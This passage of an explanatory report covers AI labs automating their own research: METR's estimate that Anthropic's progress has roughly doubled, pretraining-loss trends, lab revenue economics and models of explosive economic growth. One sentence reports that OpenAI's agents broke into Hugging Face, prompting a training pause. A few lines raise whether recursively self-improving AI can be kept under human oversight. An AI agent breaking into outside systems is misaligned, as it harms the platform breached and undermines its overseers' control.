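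Davidson proposes that labs correct for this by testing new algorithms at the old scale. Suppose a lab trains its 2026 model with three times the computing power it used for its 2025 model, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed ten times the 2025 amount to match the new model. The usual method divides ten by three, giving an efficiency gain of 3.3. If the new algorithms, trained with only the 2025 amount, match what the old ones could do with 2.5 times as much, the corrected gain is 2.5. Davidson expects the correction to be small in practice, but with these illustrative numbers it lowers the estimate of λ/β by about a quarter, which would reduce Forethought's central value from 1.2 to 0.9.

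The source of the efficiency gains also matters. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public data and training methods from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models 3.7 times. Their largest runs used about a millionth of the computing power in Davidson's example, so they would have missed methods that only work at scale. If the result holds for larger models, the feedback loop depends more on whether AI can produce and select good data than on whether it can invent new model designs.

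### The shortage of computing power for experiments

Researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips. If AI multiplies the number of researchers while the number of chips stays the same, the additional researchers may spend their time waiting for a turn. How much this matters depends on how well labor can substitute for computing power. Suppose the two are equally important and a lab's labor grows while its chips do not:

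| How labor and computing power combine | Research effort with 10 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| Either can replace the other (average) | 5.5 times | unlimited |
| Partial substitutes (geometric mean) | 3.2 times | unlimited |
| Poor substitutes (harmonic mean) | 1.8 times | 2 times |

With partial substitutes, effort rises only with the square root of A. An estimate of λ/β that counts labor and computing power together as effort must then exceed 2, instead of 1, for progress to accelerate. With poor substitutes, progress eventually slows whatever the ratio, because effort can at most double while ideas keep getting harder to find.

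Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. If software that is twice as good also halves the compute an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Experiments and labor then grow together, and the threshold for λ/β returns to 1.

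That reply works best for experiments whose size stays the same. If a lab can judge an idea only by testing it in a model near the size of its largest one, it may use efficiency gains to run bigger tests instead of more tests. The number of chips is also growing. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that computing power triples each year. A shortage of chips might therefore limit progress to a pace that is still very fast by ordinary standards.

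### How much research AI does already

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The figure shows that AI's role has grown quickly, but it does not measure how much faster research has become. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger if Claude also speeds up the work that people lead, or smaller if Claude leads projects that nobody would otherwise have done. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's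 research by mid-2027 and perhaps does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to hand over to Claude as the first 26% was.

Judgment may be one of the harder parts of research to automate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

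Kwa tried to calculate the speed-up from the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged, which was eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI didn't help with the other half, their output would rise to about 2.8 times its earlier level (the square root of 8). That figure barely changes when Kwa varies how well code can substitute for other research work. But research also needs computing power, so Kwa estimates that research as a whole becomes only about 1.8 times as fast.

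That stability disappears at higher figures. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) reports from the prospectus that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Putting 45 into Kwa's formulas gives researchers 3.7 to 12 times their old output, depending on how well code substitutes for other work. The low end would require people to code about 550 times as fast per hour, so much of the new code is probably long-winded or of little value. Kwa gives examples of such code from METR, including a web interface for watching AI agents run.

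People's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up are hardly more reliable. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Today's tools are far better, but METR (2026) still urges caution about self-reported speed-ups of two to four times, because experiments comparing researchers with and without AI are very difficult to run now that many developers are unwilling to work without it.

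### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement as 1.9 times the previous pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

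METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute, and only the algorithms have sped up, so they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If these matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress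 also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

These results count against the strongest version of the bottleneck objection. If labor and computing power combined as in the bottom row of the table above, and λ were 1, algorithms could never improve more than twice as fast as before, however much labor AI supplied. Cotra's estimate is already at or above that limit. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that AI progress has turned into research labor much more readily than expected, but makes little change to the earlier view of how far labor can replace computing power. A bottleneck could still appear after the first doubling of speed, and Davidson always considered this version of the objection more plausible.

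Anthropic's acceleration may also have an explanation that involves no feedback. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

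METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but thinks AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued. The coming year should help to settle this, because a new training method raises the rate of progress once, while a feedback loop with λ/β above 1 would keep raising it.

### What pretraining loss shows

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Labs then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that this measure is key to understanding AI progress.

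METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all tested on part of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Training a model for particular tests can inflate its scores on them, but it is harder to lower loss this way. Many of those tests have also become too easy to be useful.

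But we can't tell from a fall in loss alone who or what caused it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simple alternative explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then released a model around March 2026 that its president described as two years of research coming together. The company may have applied a backlog of human discoveries at once and then used chips it already had to train larger models. If so, the loss should soon return to improving at roughly its old rate.

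Loss also fails to capture some large gains in capability. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149 for them, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models became far more useful. The test set was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it.

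Broader capability scores do not show the same sharp break. METR has since suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Whatever the reason, "seven times faster" is not a sound input for a forecast of capabilities, let alone one of revenue.

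### "Closing the loop" in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic has told investors that it intends to start this feedback loop. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the prospectus in detail, considers "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the company's core business plan. By his account, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

The prospectus's warning that Anthropic may "imminently" see dramatically accelerated progress refers to a threshold in the company's safety policy. Cotra explains that the company meets it when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic did not yet think AI had doubled the speed of its research. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that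 the company has now crossed the threshold. Crossing it would not establish that λ/β is above 1, because research can double in speed and then stop accelerating.

Anthropic earlier described full recursive self-improvement as a state in which only computing power limits the pace of progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company was least certain about whether such AI could be kept under control. If Anthropic is right about the limit, its long-term compute contracts will help determine how fast it can do research, as well as how many customers it can serve. How much of that research would turn into sales is a separate question.

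Anthropic also wants the world to be able to slow or pause frontier AI development. Its chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants rules that bind the whole industry. An investor who expects recursive self-improvement must therefore also estimate the chance that governments, or the labs acting together, will delay it.

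## Why more capable AI need not bring more revenue or profit

A lab profits from a new capability only if customers buy a lot of it, at a price above cost, for long enough to repay the research. Faster research does not guarantee any of this. It improves the lab's next model, but it also makes the current one cheaper, and rivals' research may be speeding up too.

### What cheaper AI does to total spending

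When a price falls, total spending can rise or fall. The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, ε (epsilon), which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If ε is constant, the quantity people buy is proportional to price^(−ε). Spending is price times quantity, so it is proportional to price^(1−ε). Suppose the price of a cognitive task, such as translating a manual, falls by 90%:

| Elasticity | Quantity bought | Total spending |
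|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

If the price of AI falls by 90% and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers use about three times as much AI, but sellers lose about two thirds of their revenue. Growth in usage therefore does not prove that revenue is growing. The effect compounds with further price cuts. After a second 90% cut, revenue is a tenth of its original level if the elasticity is 0.5, and ten times that level if it is 1.5.

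The price of AI of a given ability has fallen by almost half every quarter for three years, or about 13-fold a year, according to an October 2026 note on superintelligence from Deutsche Bank's research institute, summarized in 新浪网's *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026). Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the abilities of the best models of 2023 had become about 1,000 times cheaper.

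List prices, which labs set per token (a short piece of text), have fallen more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price per token halves every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, with no clear trend for flagship models. Models that reason at length cost 31.5 times as much as the others on average. These findings are compatible with the much steeper falls above, because a lab that launches a better flagship at last year's price makes intelligence cheaper without changing its list prices.

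Demirer and colleagues also estimated the elasticity using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers pay to use models from many companies. They compared day-to-day price changes among companies that run the same model and estimated an elasticity just above 1. Some of that response comes from customers switching between sellers, so the elasticity for the whole market is probably lower. In the long run it could be much higher, because a firm may need a year to redesign a product around cheap AI. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found demand inelastic overall, although some very cheap and fast models attracted so many new uses that total consumption rose.

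With an elasticity of 1.1, a 13-fold price cut raises spending by only 29%. Anthropic's revenue grew about 14-fold in the year to the first half of 2026. Price cuts of that size could explain such growth only if the elasticity were about 2, so most of the growth probably came from new customers and better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant, even as each level of ability became far cheaper. The journal version of their study, as quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, found that firms were upgrading. The median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

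On some tasks, such as translation, customers will gain little from a better model once they have one that is good enough. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers use models close to the best available, while people doing translation or role-play mostly use much weaker ones. If AGI did all of today's cognitive work well, a lab could charge more for further improvements only where customers wanted something that no person or existing model could do. On other work, labs would compete on price.

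Elasticity can also change abruptly when AI becomes cheaper than a worker. Suppose employers need a million hours of some task and pay people $25 an hour for it. AI of the same quality earns nothing at $30 an hour. At $24, it takes all the work and earns $24 million. If the price then falls 90%, to $2.40, and the elasticity over that range is 0.5, revenue drops to $7.6 million. An analyst who extrapolated from the initial jump in revenue would badly overestimate what the AI will earn later.

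### Why sales can trail capability

Having to check AI's work is a practical obstacle to turning capability into revenue. According to METR data in Deutsche Bank's note, the best models can complete software tasks that take a human expert 16 hours, up from four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023. But these figures are for a 50% success rate, so someone has to find out which attempts failed. Suppose an expert charges $1,600 for a 16-hour task, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking it costs $400. If the expert redoes the failures, the average cost is $1,220, a saving of 24%. At a 90% success rate, the average falls to $580. If the model were perfect but its work still needed checking, the average would be $420, of which the lab would receive $20.

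AI models do worse in tests on real work than on most benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 trial in which six models attempted tasks from the institute's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of capabilities. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site that covered the Deutsche Bank note, reports that the best agents could automate only 20% of a set of real freelance projects.

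Even when a model is good enough, companies need time to reorganize around it. Jim Reid, head of macroeconomic research at Deutsche Bank's institute, said in July that AI had more potential to raise productivity than anything he had seen in his career, but that firms would take "a number of years" to embed it properly (Fortune, 2026). The bank's October note cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's productivity J-curve, in which firms' measured productivity first falls as they spend heavily on training, software and new procedures, then rises later.

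Contracts and regulation can slow adoption further. Wallstreetcn cites the bank's example of Pakistan, where buyers must keep paying for 3.6 gigawatts of coal power for decades, although cheap rooftop solar has cut the plants' use to below 20% of capacity. Banks, utilities, drug makers and defense firms have similar protection for a time. New companies can move faster because they have no old systems to integrate. The bank also estimates that firms are adopting AI about three times as fast as they adopted the internet, mobile or cloud computing. Slow adoption by established firms may therefore delay a lab's sales less than it harms those firms.

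The labs' own research also competes with customers for computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and customers in 2025, and gave research the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers in 2025.

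Researchers now use finished models heavily as well. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using over $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were using over $7,000. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that AI agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day its research staff worked. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that this spending was doubling about every month. A thousand researchers using $600 a day would consume about $150 million of AI in a year, or 0.3% of OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion. If their use doubled every month for six more months, it would reach $9.6 billion a year. This use brings in no revenue, and when chips are scarce, some of it displaces sales.

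When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in one week. Researchers working on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, which shows that computing power is valuable inside a lab. A lab that restricts a model may therefore spend as much on computing power as before without having more to sell.

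Labs sometimes have a better model that they are not yet selling. Willison (2026) guesses that OpenAI researchers' spending jumped in late July because they gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Safety concerns can lengthen such delays. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It has also promised to slow or stop the release of systems that it cannot adequately safeguard.

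Such a delay can reduce total revenue as well as postpone it. If a model would sell well for twelve months before rivals matched it, holding it back for three months loses a quarter of those sales, unless the rivals are delayed too. The lab might still gain from using the model in research during those months, but investors would see no revenue from that research until a later product went on sale.

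### Paying for the investment in the meantime

If revenue lags behind capability, someone has to pay for the chips until revenue catches up. Deutsche Bank estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will invest almost $800 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion a year around 2030, according to 新浪网. The bank expects AI revenue outside China to exceed $200 billion in 2026, up from less than $1 billion in 2022. Investors have to judge whether ordinary customers can support spending on this scale before recursive self-improvement arrives, if it does.

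As a rough calculation, suppose the $800 billion buys equipment that lasts five years, and its owners require a 10% return. They would need about $211 billion a year from the equipment bought in 2026. If they invest the same amount every year through 2030, they will need about $1.06 trillion in 2031, because all five years' purchases will still have to earn their return. AI revenue would have to grow by about 40% a year from $200 billion to match this, not counting the cost of electricity, staff or the labs' research. Growth of 20% a year would produce less than half the required revenue.

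That probably overstates the requirement, since not all the investment is for AI, and buildings last much longer than chips. But the starting figure for revenue is also uncertain. In an interview with excessreturnspod (*Full Transcript*), the technology analyst Azeem Azhar estimated spending on generative AI outside China at only $110 billion for the year to June 2026. From that base, revenue would have to grow by about 50% a year. The Atlanta Fed (2026) estimated much higher spending, about $280 billion in 2026 by private firms in the United States alone. It surveyed firms and multiplied their expected AI spending of $2,068 per employee by total private employment. The survey covers all AI investment, much of which may never reach a company that sells AI models.

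In September 2025 the consultancy Bain & Company predicted an $800 billion shortfall in the revenue needed to pay for AI's computing power (Fortune, 2025). Revenue has grown very quickly since then, but so has investment. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a projection that the five companies' capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. The companies can borrow the difference for a while, and another Epoch AI analysis, using Anthropic as its example, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power.

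In Deutsche Bank's base case, wider adoption and new business models are enough for the investment to pay off without superintelligence. The bank's cost estimates also suggest a reason to wait before training an AGI-scale model, which it assumes would take 10^30 arithmetic operations. Training one in four months with Nvidia's current Vera Rubin chips would take about 7.8 million chips, 26 gigawatts of electricity and $900 billion of hardware. If costs keep falling as they have, the hardware might cost $200 billion by 2030, less than a quarter as much, and a single training run might cost about $20 billion. However, a lab that waited might lose its customers in the meantime.

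### Rival models and prices near cost

Competition could eliminate even the $5 profit in the earlier contract-drafting example, where an AI service charged $20 for a draft that cost $15 to provide. If a second lab offers equally good drafts, it can take the first lab's customers by charging $19. The first lab can then cut its price to $18, and both have reason to keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $15. At that price, sales cover the cost of running the model but none of the cost of developing it.

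If competition had pushed Anthropic's prices down to the cost of running its models in 2025, the company would have had no revenue left for training. Using projections from late that year, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic took in $4.5 billion in revenue and spent $2.7 billion running models for customers. The remaining $1.8 billion covered less than half of the $4.1 billion it spent on training.

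Dubach argues in *Is AI Really Eating the World?* that several labs would probably reach AGI at about the same time and compete on price, since past leads have lasted only months. Most of the gains would then go to the labs' customers, such as drug companies that develop better drugs. Recursive self-improvement might make the competition harsher. If AI at every lab searches for the best methods using similar chips and data, the labs could end up with nearly identical products.

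William Nordhaus's work on earlier innovations supports this pessimism about profits. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005) concludes that the profits American firms earn from innovation, beyond the normal return on their capital, are a minuscule fraction of the benefit to society. Nordhaus's 2004 working paper estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the value overall. Their share was about 7% at first, and competition eroded it by about 20% a year.

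If AI's innovators kept 2.2% of the value they created, Nordhaus's average for the whole economy, AI would have to create $12.5 trillion of value a year, roughly a tenth of present world output, for all of them together to earn $275 billion. Damodaran's forecast implies that much annual operating profit for Anthropic alone in 2036. The comparison slightly overstates the value required, because operating profit includes a normal return on capital and Nordhaus's figure does not. His average also includes many inventions that were easy to copy, and some companies keep far more than 2.2%. It is a reasonable starting point for estimating an industry's profit, but a poor guide to the profit of its most successful firm.

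Evidence from the AI market is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter usually kept its position for only a few months, and that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in 2025. None of the ten most popular models at the end of the year had existed ten months earlier. Du measured market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is equivalent to a market going from about two equal sellers to about five.

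Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, expose the labs to the most direct price competition. More than 20 companies may offer the same model, so none can charge much more than the cost of running it. In the later journal version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis found that these models were about 90% cheaper than closed models of similar ability. But the 2025 version found that open-weight models' share of tokens was consistently below 30%. If they supplied 30% of tokens at a tenth of the price of the rest, their sellers would collect only about 4% of the revenue.

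Customers have good reason to pay more for a closed model when mistakes are expensive. Suppose a coding task costs $5 with a closed model and $0.50 with an open one, and each failure wastes an hour of a programmer's time, worth $100. The closed model is the better buy if its failure rate is more than 4.5 percentage points lower. Its advantage shrinks as open models become reliable at the same task. In cybersecurity, open models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI, so a lab might have only about that long to charge extra for a given level of skill.

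Open-weight developers can reduce the leading labs' profits without earning much themselves. According to Epoch AI's overview of AI finances, China's six leading AI companies, several of which publish their models, have only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But a customer can get a discount from a leading lab by threatening to switch to a free model, without ever using it. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* models this market. In its analysis, customers with low-value uses take the cheaper alternative, customers with high-value uses stay, and the closed lab does best by cutting prices for those in between.

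But if price competition kept every lab from recovering its research costs, some would leave the market or stop training new models, and the rest could raise prices again. This may happen slowly, because Google and Meta can pay for AI research with money from their other businesses. Dubach also thinks the large cloud companies could profit by bundling models with their other services, even if the models alone earned nothing.

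### How a lab might keep its profits

Recursive self-improvement could widen a lab's research lead until it dominates, or let its rivals catch up, depending on the returns to research. Suppose a lab follows the equation in the previous section, its software first doubles in quality in six months, and a rival follows the same path six months behind. If λ/β is 2, the leader's software is 2 times as good as the rival's after 6 months, 2.9 times after 12 months and 12 times after 18. If λ/β is 0.5, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5 and then to 1.3 over the same period.

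A large technical lead is worth only what customers will pay for it. If rivals sell contract drafts for $15, and the leader's draft saves a customer another $30 of a lawyer's time, the leader can charge up to $45. If the rivals' drafts are already good enough to use unchecked, better quality earns the leader nothing extra, but lower costs still increase its profit. If its software is 12 times as efficient, the leader could produce the draft for $1.25, match the $15 price and keep $13.75.

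Selling a model also helps rivals copy it. They can train a smaller model to imitate its answers, a technique called distillation. A lab can reduce this risk by keeping its best model private, but then it has to find another way to profit from it.

Scarce computing power can keep prices above cost even when the models are identical, because a lab gains from cutting its price only if it can serve the customers it attracts. Suppose a draft costs $15 to produce and 100 million customers would each pay at least that much, but the world's chips can produce only 60 million drafts. Sellers can raise the price until 40 million customers drop out, perhaps at $40, and earn $25 on each draft.

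The labs may not keep that $25. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI points out, so the hardware's owners can take much of the gain by charging more when a contract comes up for renewal. Wallstreetcn reports that the price of renting an AI chip for a year rose by about a third over the past year. A lab with a long contract at the old price keeps the difference until the contract ends. Anthropic's long-term compute contracts could therefore be a bargain if chips stay scarce, but a heavy burden if they don't. Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, so chips will stay scarce only if demand keeps up.

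Labs could also stop selling their best AI and use it to make something else. In Dubach's argument, value goes to the users of AI, and a lab can become one of them. If an hour of computing power earns $100 from customers but produces $300 worth of drug discoveries inside the lab, the lab should use that hour itself. Its revenue would fall while the company became more valuable, so anyone who valued it by its current sales would undervalue it.

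AI alone rarely makes a finished product. A drug, for example, also needs clinical trials, a regulator's approval and a factory. Deutsche Bank expects assets that a model cannot copy to keep their value when intelligence becomes cheap, and Wallstreetcn lists proprietary data, operating licenses, close customer relationships, machinery and land among them. The list does not include code, analysis or most professional work billed by the hour. A lab would have to buy or build such assets, and if its rivals did the same with equally good AI, they would compete away the profits on drugs much as they had on tokens. A lab can more easily use AI in its own research, because it already has the chips, staff and data.

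### How long a profit lasts

The factors above affect how much profit a lab makes in a given year, but an investor valuing the lab must also judge how long that profit will last. The history of software gives some reason for caution. In *人工智能70年*, 张 cites another Deutsche Bank study, which gives the example of Internet Explorer displacing Netscape and then losing its own lead to Chrome.

The constant-growth formula can include this risk. Let h be the chance each year that a product becomes obsolete and earns nothing from then on. Each expected payment then equals the one before it times (1 + g) × (1 − h) ÷ (1 + r), and the sum of the payments is approximately

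value = next year's cash ÷ (r + h − g)

The exact denominator also includes g × h, which is small enough to ignore when growth is slow. With cash of 10 next year, r at 10% and g at 3%:

| Yearly chance of obsolescence h | Average life | Value | Part of the value from cash after year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | unlimited | 143 | 52% |
| 5% | 20 years | 83 | 31% |
| 10% | 10 years | 59 | 18% |
| 20% | 5 years | 37 | 6% |
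| 50% | 2 years | 18 | almost none |

Raising h from 0% to 20% removes about three quarters of the value, although next year's cash is the same. For the product to be worth 143 again, its cash would have to grow by about 29% a year for as long as it survived (at that growth rate, g × h is too large to leave out of the calculation). With Nordhaus's numbers, where innovators start with 7% of the benefit and their share shrinks by 20% a year, the same formula gives them 1.8% of the benefit's total present value, close to the published 2.2%.

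Faster AI progress tends to raise both growth (g) and the yearly chance of obsolescence (h). Suppose it raises g from 3% to 13% a year and h from 5% to 25%. With g × h included, the value falls from 82 to 40. An investor who correctly predicted the acceleration could still lose money, because the product would probably become obsolete sooner even though its sales grew faster.

A company can outlive its products by replacing them, but the research costs money. If a product generates cash of 10 and has a 20% yearly chance of becoming obsolete, its owner would spend up to 7.4 of that 10 on research that removed the risk entirely. If the owner spent 7.4, and research costs grew as fast as the cash, the business would last forever but be worth only 37, the same as without the research. Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it closes the loop, so much of its spending on recursive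 self-improvement may be defensive in this way.

Obsolescence also makes slow adoption more costly. With r at 10%, delaying all of a product's cash by three years reduces its value by a quarter. If the product also has a 20% chance of becoming obsolete in each of those years, it has only about an even chance of surviving until customers are ready, and the same delay reduces its value by 62%.

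## Models of economic growth after work is automated

The valuations of Anthropic described earlier assume that the economy around the company hardly changes. World output is about $120 trillion a year. The $1 trillion of revenue that Damodaran expects in 2036 will be about 0.65% of world output if output grows 2.5% a year, but only 0.06% if it grows 30% a year. Economists calculate output from a production function, an equation that relates it to labor, capital and technology. Automation changes the equation by letting capital do work that only people could do before.

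### If capital can do all the work

Suppose output is Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7, where K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labor and A is the level of technology. Doubling both capital and labor doubles output, but investment can increase only capital. Doubling capital alone raises output by 23%, and doubling it again raises output by another 23% but costs twice as much. Eventually all investment goes into replacing equipment that wears out, and output grows only through growth in population and technology.

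Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, work out what happens when machines can do every task. Output becomes simply A × K, so twice as many machines produce twice as much, however many there are already. If people invest a fraction s of output, a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, and technology improves at rate g, then

growth rate of output = g + s × A − δ

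Suppose a dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year, roughly as it does now, and that s is 25%, δ is 5% and g is 1%. Growth then starts at about 4.3% a year and rises as A improves, but it takes about 140 years to reach 30%. Full automation causes explosive growth sooner only if the machines are cheap relative to what they produce or also speed up research.

Aghion and colleagues call this steady acceleration a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any given time. In a Type II explosion, or singularity, output becomes infinite in finite time. This can occur when machines do all the research too, because more output funds more research machines, and their discoveries raise the output of every other machine.

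### Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) applies estimates from real economies to this argument. It cites an estimate that λ/β, the ratio that decides whether AI software progress accelerates, is only about 0.32 for productivity in the whole American economy. At that value, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by 25%. If machines do all production and research, doubling their number doubles output directly, and the extra research raises it by another 25%, to 2.5 times its original level. That output can support more than twice as many machines, so growth accelerates. The conclusion holds as long as doubling the machines would raise output by more than about 60% before counting the research, so it allows for some shortage of land or energy.

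Explosive growth is possible even without better technology if AI workers are cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a computer able to match the human brain costs about $15,000. If such a computer could do an average American worker's job, and people invested 20% of output, their model gives growth of about 30% a year. But if the brain performs ten times as many operations a second as they assume, which is within the range of expert estimates, the computer costs $150,000 and growth is only about 6%. Hardware prices have been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the cost would fall back to $15,000 in about eight years. The calculation leaves out the robots that AI would need for physical work.

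They also consider nine objections. Regulation could delay automation, but they doubt that governments could hold back so valuable a technology worldwide for decades. Physical resources must run out eventually, but people have built on only 1.5% of the world's habitable land, and energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. Room for a hundredfold expansion would allow about 18 years of growth at 30% a year. A more immediate limit may be how fast factories, power stations and chip plants can multiply. China's economy grew about 15% a year at its fastest, half the required rate.

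Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AGI arrives this century. Nearly all the models produce explosive growth once AI can replace labor in every task, so this estimate reflects how far they trust the models. Nobody has been able to test the models under that condition because no economy has ever met it.

### GATE: from chips to output and back

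The models so far take automation as given. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model that calculates how fast it happens, with spending on AI as both a cause and a result. Each year the simulated economy divides its output among consumption, chips, research on better chips, research on better software, and ordinary capital. GATE has three parts:

- **AI development.** Spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the software.
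- **Automation.** Larger training runs let AI do a larger fraction of all work tasks. The remaining compute runs "digital workers" on those tasks, and their number is the available compute divided by what each one needs.
- **The wider economy.** Human and digital workers, together with capital and a fixed resource such as land, produce output, and part of it goes back into AI.

Each tenfold increase in effective compute raises the fraction of tasks that AI can do by the same amount. Suppose AI can do 10% of tasks when automation begins, and full automation needs a million times as much compute. Each tenfold increase then automates another 15% of tasks. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, full automation takes six years, or ten years if it needs ten billion times as much compute. Nobody knows the true requirement, which largely determines when growth takes off.

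With GATE's default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls extremely unlikely. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that the model also puts 20% of world output into AI immediately, or nearly $20 trillion a year. That is about 25 times what Deutsche Bank expects the five largest American cloud companies to invest in 2026.

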